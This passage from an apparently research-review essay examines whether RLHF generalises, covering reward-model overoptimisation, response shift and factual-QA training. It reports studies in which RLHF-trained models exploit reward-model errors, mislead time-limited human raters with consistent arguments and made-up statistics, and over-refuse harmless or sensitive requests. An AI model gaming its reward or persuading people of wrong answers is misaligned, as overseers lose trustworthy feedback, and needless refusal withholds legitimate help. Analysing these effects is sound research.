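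By this measure, Sequential Instructions is slightly closer to the training data than the held-out set is. The tasks changed in structure and difficulty. The experiment therefore suggests that RLHF helped with multi-part requests, which is a narrower claim than that RLHF helps more as inputs get further from the training data.

Length could account for some of even this narrower advantage. Kirk and colleagues note that RLHF models tend to write longer outputs than other models, and Janiak and colleagues found this tendency strong in AlpacaFarm's PPO model. Sequential Instructions was generated by text-davinci-003 from a prompt that asked for outputs under 100 words. That is enough for a simple request, but not for an explanation of the renormalisation group with three applications and a discussion of scaling laws. A model that writes more would win unusually easily against such short references.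 The win rates were not adjusted for length, so the experiment can't separate the effect of better generalisation from that of longer outputs.

#### The human check

Kirk and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's judgements matched people's by having two people compare the models' summaries with the references for 25 inputs from each of the two summarisation sets. The table gives win rates in percent.

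| Judge and model | Reddit posts | News articles | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, RLHF | 40 | 24 | 16 points |
| GPT-4, SFT | 40 | 8 | 32 points |
| People, RLHF | 48 | 30 | 18 points |
| People, SFT | 40 | 30 | 10 points |

In GPT-4's ratings, SFT's performance fell twice as much as RLHF's on news. In the human ratings, it fell less than RLHF's, and the two models were equally good at summarising news. GPT-4's 24% and 8% amount to six and two wins out of 25. With so few summaries, chance could easily have produced either pattern.

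On SFT's news summaries, GPT-4 and the human raters agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict, although Kirk and colleagues describe the agreement between them as good. The two gave the same verdict 72% of the time. GPT-4 rejected 92% of the summaries and the people rejected 70%, so two judges choosing at random at those rates would agree about 67% of the time. GPT-4 may have been harsher on these summaries than people were, which would exaggerate RLHF's absolute advantage on the shifted set.

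The study included no human check of GPT-4's judgments on the instruction-following task, because AlpacaEval's developers had already validated GPT-4 as a judge. The result most favourable to RLHF, the smaller gap on Sequential Instructions, therefore has no human check of its own.

#### Data and tuning

RLHF also had information that SFT lacked. In the summarisation task, only the reward model was trained on the human comparisons, and the best-of-16 result suggests that this extra data could explain the whole gain without reinforcement learning. Kirk and colleagues did not test DPO or any other method that trains on the same comparisons without a reward model. They acknowledge that other methods might generalise as well as RLHF while losing less variety.

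The SFT baseline may have been weaker than it needed to be. Kirk and colleagues tried three learning rates for the LLaMA summarisation model and chose the lowest, so an even lower one might have worked better. They chose that rate by loss on held-out Reddit summaries, which measures how well the model predicts the reference text, whereas they chose the RLHF model by its reward. The WebGPT team had found that tuning SFT carefully removed much of the apparent benefit of reinforcement learning. The same might be true here, though there's no evidence that it is.

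RLHF's answers still won more often than SFT's on every set, but these points make it hard to justify Lambert's stronger claim that RLHF generalises far better across domains.

### A partial replication that scored factuality

Janiak and colleagues also started from LLaMA 7B and used AlpacaFarm, AlpacaEval and Sequential Instructions, but they used LLaMA-3.1-70B to judge several qualities of each response separately. One was factuality, which they define as accuracy and completeness. The judge model assessed whether each response was at least as factual as a reference answer. Its judgments matched those of human experts 77.6% of the time on factuality and 63.2% on conciseness.

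Besides PPO and DPO, they tested two related methods. KTO learns from labels that mark single answers as desirable or undesirable, and ORPO adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss. The table gives the percentage of responses that the judge rated at least as good as the reference.

| Method | Factuality, held-out AlpacaFarm | Factuality, AlpacaEval | Factuality, Sequential Instructions | Conciseness, AlpacaEval |
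|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 74.0 | 60.5 | 75.8 | 48.7 |
| Best-of-16 | 75.6 | 62.6 | 82.9 | 33.5 |
| PPO | 77.6 | 58.9 | 75.4 | 56.1 |
| DPO | 76.5 | 66.2 | 85.0 | 25.6 |
| KTO | 79.7 | 66.9 | 85.8 | 31.9 |
| ORPO | 77.6 | 62.1 | 81.1 | 44.1 |

PPO scored higher than SFT on the held-out set but slightly lower on both shifted sets. PPO's score fell by about 19 points from the held-out set to AlpacaEval, compared with 13.5 for SFT. On Sequential Instructions, PPO lost 2 points while SFT gained 2. The differences between PPO and SFT in these changes have standard errors of about 3 points, so they are not evidence that PPO is more robust and are too uncertain to establish that it is less robust.

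Janiak and colleagues nevertheless write that SFT had the weakest factual generalisation of the methods they tested, and that this is consistent with the earlier study. Their scores don't show that SFT generalised worse than PPO. They also say the earlier study found that SFT leads to overfitting, and that RLHF performs better on shifted inputs but may make models harder to control. Kirk and colleagues did find that RLHF performed better, but they did not measure controllability, and SFT's gap was no larger than RLHF's on two of the three shifts.

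The scores in the table come from sampling at a temperature of 1.0. The study also sampled at 0.1, which gives less varied answers, and reports two conflicting sets of factuality scores for PPO at that setting. In one, PPO scores above SFT on both shifted sets, and in the other it scores below, so the study is weak evidence about PPO in either direction.

It is also only a partial replication. AlpacaFarm's SFT model was trained only on instructions, but the preference data for the later methods also included examples about refusing harmful requests. Janiak and colleagues tuned PPO's KL penalty to keep the policy close to the SFT model, because the model began refusing harmless requests when it moved further away. PPO might have gained more with a weaker penalty. Best-of-16 used the same reward model and scored 7 points higher than SFT on Sequential Instructions, so the reward model could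 give higher scores to answers that the judge rated more factual, but training with PPO did not produce better answers.

Methods that wrote longer answers also tended to get higher factuality scores. On AlpacaEval, ranking the methods from most to least concise gives almost the same order as ranking them from least to most factual, with only DPO and KTO swapped. This may be because the definition of factuality includes completeness, so a longer answer can score higher without containing fewer errors. PPO, the most concise method, was the only one that gained nothing over SFT on the shifted sets. AlpacaFarm's original PPO model wrote long answers and had a clear advantage over SFT. Different preference data could explain both the shorter answers and the lost advantage, but the pattern is what one would expect if much of RLHF's lead in the earlier study came from longer answers.

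### From preferred answers to correct ones

Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4 judge which response was better overall, rather than testing their models on questions with known answers. A fluent explanation of the renormalisation group that covered every part of the request could therefore beat a more accurate one that left out scaling laws. Summaries are easier to check for accuracy because the source text is in the prompt, but this also means that summarisation doesn't test whether a model can recall a fact. It is closer to answering questions about a supplied passage.

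RLHF's advantage on Sequential Instructions could plausibly carry over to questions with several parts. An RLHF model may be more likely than an SFT model to address every part of a question about when the Suez Canal opened, who paid for it and why it mattered. There is much less reason to expect a benefit when the question is only what year the canal opened, because being more thorough or structuring the answer better won't help a model that can't retrieve the date.

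The finding that the reward model held up under the shift is even harder to apply to closed-book questions. On CNN/DailyMail, the reward model was given the article and could compare each summary with it. With a closed-book question, it gets only the question and the proposed answer. To prefer 1869 to 1896 as the year the canal opened, it must either have learned the date or rely on cues such as confidence and style. A model trained on comparisons of summaries or general instructions may have learned little about which dates are right.

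## How the result depends on the quality of the reward

A reward model that has not learned when the Suez Canal opened will sometimes score a wrong date above the right one. Best-of-N sampling limits the damage because it can only select a wrong date that the SFT model has already generated. Reinforcement learning, however, changes the policy so that it gives high-scoring answers more often. If a confident tone raises the score whether or not the date is right, the policy learns to sound confident, including on questions it can't answer.

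*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 paper by Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI, works out the mildest version of this problem. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both follow normal distributions. An answer that scores $s$ points above average is then, on average, truly better than average by

$$s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}.$$

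In the paper's experiments, optimisation eventually made answers worse, which noise alone would not cause. If the noise varies as much as the quality does, half of every apparent gain is real, so a higher score still means a better answer on average. Real reward models must therefore make other errors, such as overrating kinds of answer that were rare in their training data but that a policy begins to produce.

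### Unfamiliar questions and unfamiliar answers

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, distinguish two kinds of shift in a reward model's inputs. In a prompt shift, the questions change, as when a reward model trained on summaries of Reddit posts scores summaries of news articles. In a response shift, the questions stay the same, but the answers come from a different model.

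Any RLHF run that changes the policy much will cause a response shift, even if every prompt is familiar. The reward model learned from earlier models' answers, and it stays fixed while the policy moves away from them. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic show how a reward model can fail on an unusual answer. They gave their reward models two answers to a question about US presidential elections. One admitted to not knowing and suggested a Google search. The other claimed to have done the search and said that there are 270 electors and a candidate needs 250 of them. (The real figures are 538 and 270.) The reward models scored the false answer much higher. They may have failed so badly because Anthropic researchers wrote the false answer, while the reward models had trained only on answers by language models.

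RLHF and best-of-N also use the reward model at different times. Best-of-N uses it to score candidate answers to every question, so performance on a shifted set depends on how well the reward model scores answers to unfamiliar questions. RLHF uses it only during training, and the policy does well on a shifted set only if what it learned on the training prompts carries over. Kirk and colleagues' reward model was nearly as accurate on news articles as on Reddit posts, which helps to explain their best-of-16 results. That accuracy has much less bearing on their RLHF results, because PPO had used the reward model only on Reddit posts.

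### How quality rises and then falls

Measuring true quality throughout training would have taken a very large number of human ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, labelled pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models, using PPO or best-of-N, and measured how the gold score changed.

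The gold score first rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the SFT model, these formulas fit the gold score's change from its starting value:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the early gain, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. Both differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve falls more slowly after its peak and reaches zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data from up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

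Larger reward models and more preference data both gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not. The KL penalty made the gold score level off sooner, but the policy scored no higher than one trained without the penalty and stopped at the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty's effect may depend on their training settings.

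The experiment introduced no unfamiliar prompts, so a shift in the responses was enough to cause the decline. The gold model is only a stand-in for people, and it has the same architecture as the models that learned from it, so it may share some of their errors. If it does, people would see quality fall before the gold score does.

In WebGPT, PPO moved much further from the SFT model than best-of-64 did, as measured by KL divergence, and produced a smaller gain. This is weak evidence that PPO was exploiting the reward model's errors, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same amount of optimisation. They advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. When they plotted the gold score against the score being optimised, the methods looked similar, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak gold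 score.

DPO has no separate reward model, but it can also overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 win rates in place of a gold score and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and related methods. A quadratic in $d$ fits about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain. Correcting the training objective for answer length did not prevent the decline in win rate and may have made it worse.

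### Scoring a policy with a second reward model

Bai and colleagues looked for overoptimisation with fewer resources by splitting their human comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one reward model and scored them with the other. Both scores should rise together if a policy is really improving, but the second model should score it lower than the first if it is exploiting the first model's quirks.

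The two scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave the higher score, and the difference grew. Larger reward models remained more reliable. The 52-billion-parameter model eventually gave low scores to policies trained against small reward models.

This test probably understates the problem. The two halves came from the same crowdworkers, who followed the same instructions, so both reward models could learn to score a confident falsehood too highly, and their scores would then agree. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward models may share such failures.

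They also saw overoptimisation without a second reward model. Some of their earlier policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. These replies scored very well for harmlessness, because a model can easily avoid harm if it doesn't try to help.

To fix this, they collected new comparisons roughly every week from the latest policies and retrained the reward model on the old and new data together. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models. This deals with the response shift, since the reward model is regularly trained on the kind of answers that the policy now gives. But more comparisons from the same crowdworkers can't correct the crowdworkers' own errors, such as failing to tell a true date from a false one.

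### How far more preference data can help

How much optimisation can a given amount of preference data support? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit from a deliberately simple model. There is a large pool of possible answers whose true qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A fraction $p$ of them are relevant to any particular prompt. After $M$ comparisons, a policy that stays within $K$ nats of the starting model can improve average quality by at most

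$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't improve answers any more, and with a real reward model it may make them worse.

More data raises the limit on improvement slowly, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If every answer in the pool is relevant to every prompt ($p = 1$), 10,000 comparisons allow an improvement of up to 4.5 standard deviations, and a million comparisons raise the limit to only 5.4. Relevance matters more. If only one answer in a thousand is relevant, the limit with 10,000 comparisons falls to 2.5 standard deviations, and the policy reaches it at about 3 nats instead of 10. In this model, a developer whose preference data has little to do with the prompts should optimise much less.

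The model is too pessimistic because it treats each comparison as information about only the answers compared. A real reward model can learn from one pair that invented references are bad and apply this to other answers. Aouad and colleagues call $p$ a stylised measure of how well preference data generalises across prompts, and it isn't central to their analysis. They also tested the dependence on data with real reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The square-root-of-a-logarithm formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. However, the experiments used best-of-N and a related way of reweighting answers, not reinforcement learning.

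### Reward-model accuracy on other people's comparisons

Lin, Seto and colleagues measured how much accuracy reward models lose when both prompts and responses change. They also compared ordinary reward models, which they call explicit, with the reward implied by DPO. A DPO-trained policy can rank two answers to a prompt by how much more likely training has made each of them:

$$r_{\text{DPO}}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

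where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before DPO. They trained both kinds on the same preference data, using three base models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and three training datasets. Each reward model then had to pick the preferred answer in held-out pairs from its own dataset and in pairs from five others.

Averaged over the nine combinations of base model and training dataset, the explicit reward models were right 76.6% of the time on familiar data and 66.3% on shifted data from the other datasets. DPO's implicit rewards were right 76.7% and 63.5% of the time. Since guessing gives 50%, the explicit models lost almost two-fifths of their advantage over chance, and the implicit ones about half. The mean drop of 3% and maximum of 7% reported for DPO in the paper's abstract measure how far it fell short of the explicit models on shifted data. The average drops from familiar to shifted data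 were larger, at 10.3 percentage points for the explicit models and 13.2 for DPO.

Noisier labels in the other datasets may explain some of that drop, but they can't fully explain the results on WebGPT's comparisons, most of which concern answers to ELI5 questions. Explicit reward models built on the smallest base model picked the preferred answer 59% to 62% of the time. WebGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, so people's judgements were much more predictable than these reward models' accuracy suggests. Training a question-answering model with one of them would mean optimising a signal that is wrong about two times in five.

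Kirk and colleagues' reward model lost much less accuracy on news articles, but its task stayed the same. Lin and colleagues changed the task, the answering models and often the annotators at once. They also tested the two kinds of shift separately on their smallest base model, and explicit reward models did better than implicit ones under both.

Lin and colleagues tested whether the difference in accuracy affects the policy. In each round, they sampled answers to new prompts from a 2-billion-parameter model, used a reward to pick the best and worst answer to each prompt, and ran DPO on those pairs. The policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval was 10.1% before these rounds. It rose to 13.9% after two rounds with the explicit reward model and to 11.1% after two with the implicit reward.

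This experiment changed only the source of the reward, but the explicit model may have done better for reasons unrelated to the shift, because it was already 2.7 points more accurate on familiar data with this base model and training dataset. A weak implicit reward also doesn't mean that DPO produces a fragile policy. DPO beat PPO on both shifted sets in Janiak and colleagues' factuality scores.

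### The same policy with reward models of different sizes

*Nemotron-Cascade*, Nvidia's 2025 training recipe, includes a more direct test of reward quality. The team trained reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and used each one to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. They tested the resulting models on mathematics, programming and ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests scored by a judge model.

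The policy trained with the 72-billion-parameter reward model scored highest on ArenaHard after the team adjusted the scores for style, which is meant to remove the effect of features such as length. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy's score depended heavily on this adjustment, and its answers grew longer during training. The smaller reward model had apparently learned to reward style more than substance, and the policy exploited this.

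Such a difference would have been hard to predict from a standard accuracy test. On RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, the smallest model scored 92.0% and the largest 95.2%. The team found that reward models with low RewardBench scores usually produced poor policies, but the highest-scoring model did not necessarily produce the best one. This fits the theoretical result in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy alone doesn't determine how well a reward model trains a policy.

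The mathematics result is closer to a test on unfamiliar questions, because the recipe excludes mathematics prompts from its RLHF stage. On the 30-question AIME25 competition, the policy trained with the largest reward model scored around 3% higher than the one trained with the smallest, or about one more correct answer. Programming scores differed by less than 1%. The experiment did not test recall of facts.

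Prompts unfamiliar to the reward model caused more serious problems. When the team included them in RLHF, training often became unstable or collapsed, which they attribute to inaccurate or misleading rewards. They give no measurements of this, but because of it they restricted RLHF to prompts from the reward model's own preference data. Larger reward models worked better on unfamiliar answers from the policy.

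Two changes to the training procedure partly compensated for using the smallest reward model. Averaging the loss within each answer before combining the answers' losses, and squashing extreme rewards into the range from −1 to 1, extended stable training from 350 steps to 950. With the largest reward model, training was stable without these changes, and results were about the same or slightly better than with them.

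In the final models, trained with the 72-billion-parameter reward model, RLHF greatly improved performance on one kind of unfamiliar task and seriously harmed it on another. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive-programming problems, rose by 9 to 11 points, although the RLHF stage contained no prompts of that kind. The team attributes this to the models becoming less verbose and repetitive, and so making better use of a limited number of reasoning tokens. On MMLU, the exam questions that come closest to testing factual knowledge, the gain was at most 0.3 points. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey exact constraints such as a word limit, scores fell by 14 to 21 points. The team thinks the reward model rewarded qualities that people like but that can conflict with such constraints.

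### Training for the worst mix of prompts

A developer could also try to make the reward model itself more robust. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, do this by changing how much each training example counts. Ordinary reward-model training minimises the average loss over the preference data. Their method minimises the loss on the worst dataset within a chosen distance $\rho$ of the original:

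$$\min_{r}\ \max_{\mathcal{D}:\, d(\mathcal{D},\, \mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}) \le \rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

In practice, the algorithm reweights the examples in each small batch. With the paper's main distance measure and $\rho = 0.1$, a batch of ten would ignore the pair with the lowest loss and count the one with the highest loss twice. If preference data contains many easy chat requests and a few hard reasoning problems, the reasoning problems have more influence. The policy stage similarly gives more weight to prompts on which the current policy earns the least reward. The paper also applies the idea to DPO.

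Mandal and colleagues trained models of 2 and 7 billion parameters on a large preference dataset and tested them on two other datasets. Their reward models were more accurate on average than ordinary ones and improved markedly on reasoning. The robust versions of policy training also did better on unfamiliar tasks.

The approach can only give more weight to examples the developer already has, so it can't prepare a reward model for facts that appear nowhere in the preference data. Some pairs have a high loss because an annotator chose the wrong answer, and the method will emphasise those mistakes too. In the policy stage, the method considers the worst case over prompts but takes the reward model's scores as given, so a policy could still learn to exploit a reward model that overrates confident falsehoods.

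### When raters approve more wrong answers

All the reward models described so far are trained to predict preferences, and several of the experiments treat a judge model's preference as the truth. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, instead compared what people approved with what was correct. They used QuALITY, the set of questions about long passages, because its answer key comes from people who had no time limit. Of the four options for each question, they kept only the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose between them and argue for its choice.

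Wen and colleagues used PPO to train two RLHF models from the same SFT model, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 fine-tuned to imitate 531 answers and arguments. One used a task-specific reward model trained on 8,525 human judgements of answers with supporting arguments. The other used a general reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask anything they like and pick the better of two replies.

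Wen and colleagues then hired 35 experienced readers as raters and gave them three minutes per question. Raters saw the passage, the question, both options and the model's argument, and stated their confidence in the model's answer. They didn't know which model had written the argument. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for an incorrect one. A rater counted as approving an answer if their stated confidence was above 50%.

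The same researchers ran a similar experiment on programming, in which ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, with no learned reward model. They chose these tests because the students also tended to check programs with a few simple tests.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after |
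|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but accuracy barely changed. After training with the task-specific reward model, the raters did worse than random guessing. The last column covers only questions that both models got wrong, so its increase can't be due to the RLHF model facing harder questions.

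The figures also show where the extra approval came from. Approving a wrong answer raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while approving a correct one raises the approval rate and lowers the error rate. If accuracy stayed exactly the same, the share of all answers that were wrong but approved must have risen by half the sum of the changes in approval rate and error rate. For the general reward model, this is (9.4 + 7.4) / 2 = 8.4 points, nearly all of the 9.4-point rise in approval. For programming, wrong answers account for the whole rise. For the task-specific reward model, approved wrong answers rose by 10.8 points and approved correct answers fell by 4.8.

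Wen and colleagues read the arguments to find out why raters accepted them. The SFT model often undermined its own arguments, for example by defending one option and then choosing the other, while the RLHF models argued consistently for the option they chose. Both kinds of model invented evidence. The SFT model's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, but one RLHF answer about open-access publishing included made-up statistics that a rater cited as the reason for agreeing.

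By the calculation above, the share of correct answers that raters approved hardly rose after RLHF. That share should also have risen if RLHF had simply taught the model to write better arguments, which is useful when the answer is right. With 250 questions per comparison, a change of a few points could be chance, so a modest benefit is still possible.

#### Why a win rate can rise without more correct answers

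Most of the evidence that RLHF does better on unfamiliar inputs consists of win rates, which can have the same problem. Suppose an RLHF model and another model each answer half of all questions correctly, independently of each other. On half the questions, only one model is right and the judge always picks it, so the two win equally often. On the other half, both are right or both are wrong, and the judge picks the RLHF model's better-written answer 70% of the time. The RLHF model then wins 60% of all comparisons. A judge who considered only correctness, and split ties evenly, would give the same win rate to a model that was 20 percentage points more accurate than the other.

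This example optimistically assumes that the judge never prefers a wrong answer to a right one. The raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment often approved wrong answers even though they could read the passage. Someone judging a closed-book answer without looking anything up would have even less information to check it against.

#### A control, and objections to the set-up

To check whether a problem with the training had kept PPO from raising accuracy, Wen and colleagues ran it again with a reward for correctness. Accuracy rose on both tasks, so PPO could improve accuracy when the reward measured it. Raters' approval of wrong answers also increased much less than under the original rewards. On QuALITY, though, the new reward did not score the arguments, which became so unconvincing that raters often said they were unsure. Those responses counted as not approving, so approval of wrong answers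 was lower partly because the arguments were less convincing.

The rise in errors was not limited to a few gullible raters. On QuALITY, the error rate rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward model and 76% with the general one. Raters used the full three minutes for both the SFT and the RLHF models, so they had not become careless.

The raters had only three minutes per question, though, and a passage of 5,000 tokens takes about a quarter of an hour to read, so they must have relied heavily on the argument. Wen and colleagues reply that much real feedback comes from anonymous users who spend about a minute. Their result is therefore a good reason to be wary of quick human judgements, but raters with an hour for each question might well have caught the invented evidence.

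A more serious objection is that the model may not have had the full passage. The paper's summary of its training data lists the question and the options as the policy's input, but not the passage. Llama 2 can process only about 4,000 tokens at once, fewer than the average passage contains, so most passages would not have fit in full. Yet some of the arguments quote the text, so it's unclear how much of it the model was given. A model with little or no access to the passage can't learn to find the right answer in it, and has few ways to increase its reward other than arguing better. RLHF on a model that could read the whole passage might have raised accuracy as well as approval.

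The programming result is also weaker evidence about RLHF than the QuALITY results, because two easy tests are much simpler to exploit than a large reward model trained on human preferences. Wen and colleagues note that they studied only two tasks and asked raters only whether an answer was correct. Raters who give more detailed feedback might be harder to mislead.

None of these tests compared familiar with unfamiliar questions, so they can't show whether RLHF makes the generalisation gap larger or smaller. They do, however, compare a general reward model with a task-specific one. The general model was trained on Chatbot Arena conversations, so QuALITY questions were a prompt shift for it, while the task-specific model was trained on judgements of the same kind of answer. Approval of wrong answers rose by about 24 points with either model. Using a reward model that was familiar with the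 questions therefore didn't protect against persuasive wrong answers, at least when the people it learned from could be persuaded by them too.

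## Factual questions with a reward for correct answers

When Wen and colleagues replaced their learned reward with one for correctness, their models' accuracy rose. Other researchers have since trained models this way on factual questions, including closed-book ones. Their experiments provide evidence about the reinforcement-learning step of RLHF, but little about human preferences.

### Four ways to train on the same questions

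The most detailed comparison is *Beyond Reasoning*, in which Yang and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They prompted each model to answer with a single entity, as concisely as possible, without reasoning first. They trained each model on one question set and then tested it on unseen questions from the same set, excluding those that asked for a fact in the training data.

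The team compared four methods:

- SFT trained the model to reproduce the reference answer.
- DPO paired the reference answer with the wrong answer that the model gave most often in 16 samples.
- Rejection fine-tuning sampled five answers to each question, kept one correct answer if there was one, and fine-tuned on it. The team repeated this for up to 15 rounds.
- Reinforcement learning used GRPO, also with five answers per question. A judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, gave each answer a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was not.

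GRPO turns these rewards into a training signal by comparing each answer with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_5)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_5)}.$$

If one answer out of five is correct, the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The correct answer has $A_i = 2$ and becomes more likely, while each wrong answer has $A_i = -0.5$ and becomes less likely. If all five are correct or all five are wrong, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward on that question.

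The table gives the percentage of held-out questions answered correctly, averaged over the three models.

| Question set | Before training | SFT | DPO | Rejection fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 55.9 | 57.3 | 57.5 | 59.5 | 65.2 |
| Natural Questions | 24.8 | 26.2 | 25.5 | 29.7 | 39.1 |
| PopQA | 20.5 | 25.8 | 21.2 | 24.9 | 27.1 |
| SimpleQA | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.3 |

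Reinforcement learning led to much higher accuracy than SFT on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. On Natural Questions, it raised Llama's accuracy from 30.15% to 46.39%, while SFT lowered it slightly, to 29.45%. PPO and GRPO gave nearly the same results, so the gain doesn't depend on which of the two is used. Larger Qwen2.5 models, with up to 72 billion parameters, gained 14 to 17 points on Natural Questions, but Yang and colleagues give no SFT scores for them.

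The results differ on PopQA, where Qwen reached 22.27% with reinforcement learning and 22.07% with SFT. On average, SFT achieved four-fifths of reinforcement learning's gain. Yang and colleagues write that SFT raises accuracy on the training questions without generalising to held-out ones, but their PopQA scores contradict this. One possible reason is that PopQA's questions follow fixed templates, and SFT may cope well when only the subject changes.

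No method produced a meaningful gain on SimpleQA. The largest change from reinforcement learning was 0.8 points, which could easily be chance with about 2,200 test questions. (Yang and colleagues report an average relative gain of about 27%, which matches an average over all four sets. Without SimpleQA it would be about 36%.)

### Transfer to other question sets

All of these scores are for held-out questions. To test shifted questions, Yang and colleagues trained on one question set and tested on another, again after removing repeated facts. Qwen's accuracy rose for every pair that did not include SimpleQA. Llama and OLMo also improved on almost every pair, and SimpleQA was the only test set on which they consistently failed to improve.

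So what the models learned was not limited to the source and style of the training questions. But in the transfer test, Yang and colleagues compared the trained models only with the models they started from, not with models trained by SFT, DPO or rejection fine-tuning. SFT on TriviaQA might also have raised accuracy on Natural Questions. The trained models had higher absolute scores on shifted questions, but the results can't show that reinforcement learning transfers better than SFT or has a smaller generalisation gap.

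Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, found similar transfer in models that reason before answering. They trained six models on a mixture of Natural Questions and WebQuestions, another set of short factual questions. Accuracy rose on average by 9.4 points on Natural Questions, and by 7.8 on TriviaQA and 8.1 on PopQA, two unfamiliar sets. It rose by 9.6 points on TruthfulQA and 2.3 on SimpleQA. Their main comparison also has no SFT baseline, and correctness was only part of the reward. The reward was higher when the subject and object of sentences in the reasoning often appeared together in Wikipedia.

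### How much depends on the judge

In a further experiment on Natural Questions, Yang and colleagues kept the training procedure but replaced the judge model's reward with an exact-match reward. The judge model still scored the test answers.

| Model | Before training | SFT | Reinforcement learning, exact match | Reinforcement learning, judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.15 | 29.45 | 32.12 | 46.39 |
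| OLMo-2-7B | 22.79 | 25.39 | 24.15 | 36.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.42 | 23.67 | 25.12 | 34.12 |

With an exact-match reward, reinforcement learning's average lead over SFT fell from 13 points to 1, and OLMo did worse than with SFT. Reinforcement learning's advantage in this study depends almost entirely on a reward that recognises correct answers in different wordings. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to sparse rewards. If a model gives the right name in a form that the reference doesn't use, all five answers can score 0, and the question then gives GRPO no training signal.

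A reward based on matching text can still work. Fan and colleagues also checked final answers by matching strings, but they accepted known aliases. They sampled 16 answers per question, which makes it more likely that at least one will match. The reasoning and the Wikipedia counts may have helped too.

The same judge was used for training and testing, so the models may have learned only to satisfy the judge, not to answer correctly. In Yang and colleagues' audit of 200 answers, the judge accepted no wrong answers, but it rejected 20% of the correct ones before training and 8% after. If those rates held for Llama on Natural Questions, its true accuracy would have risen from about 37.5% to 50%, a gain of 13 points instead of the measured 16.

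The audit included only 36 wrong answers from after training, too few to rule out some exploitation of the judge. A judge that accepted 8% of wrong answers would still have a 5% chance of accepting none in a sample that small, and that error rate would inflate Llama's score by up to about five points. Five other judge models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, also accepted none of the wrong answers, so any exploit would have to work on all of them.

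The audit did not cover answers from the SFT models. Even if the judge rejected as many correct answers from the SFT models as from the untrained models, reinforcement learning would still lead SFT by about 14 points for Llama on Natural Questions. Judge errors could explain part of the result, but probably not most of it.

### Moving probability to answers the model already holds

The models gave more correct answers even though they never saw the tested facts during training. Yang and colleagues argue that the models already held these answers but gave them too little probability. For example, when asked when the Suez Canal opened, a model might answer "1896" most often and the correct "1869" in only one sample out of ten. Training would make "1869" the usual answer without adding any knowledge.

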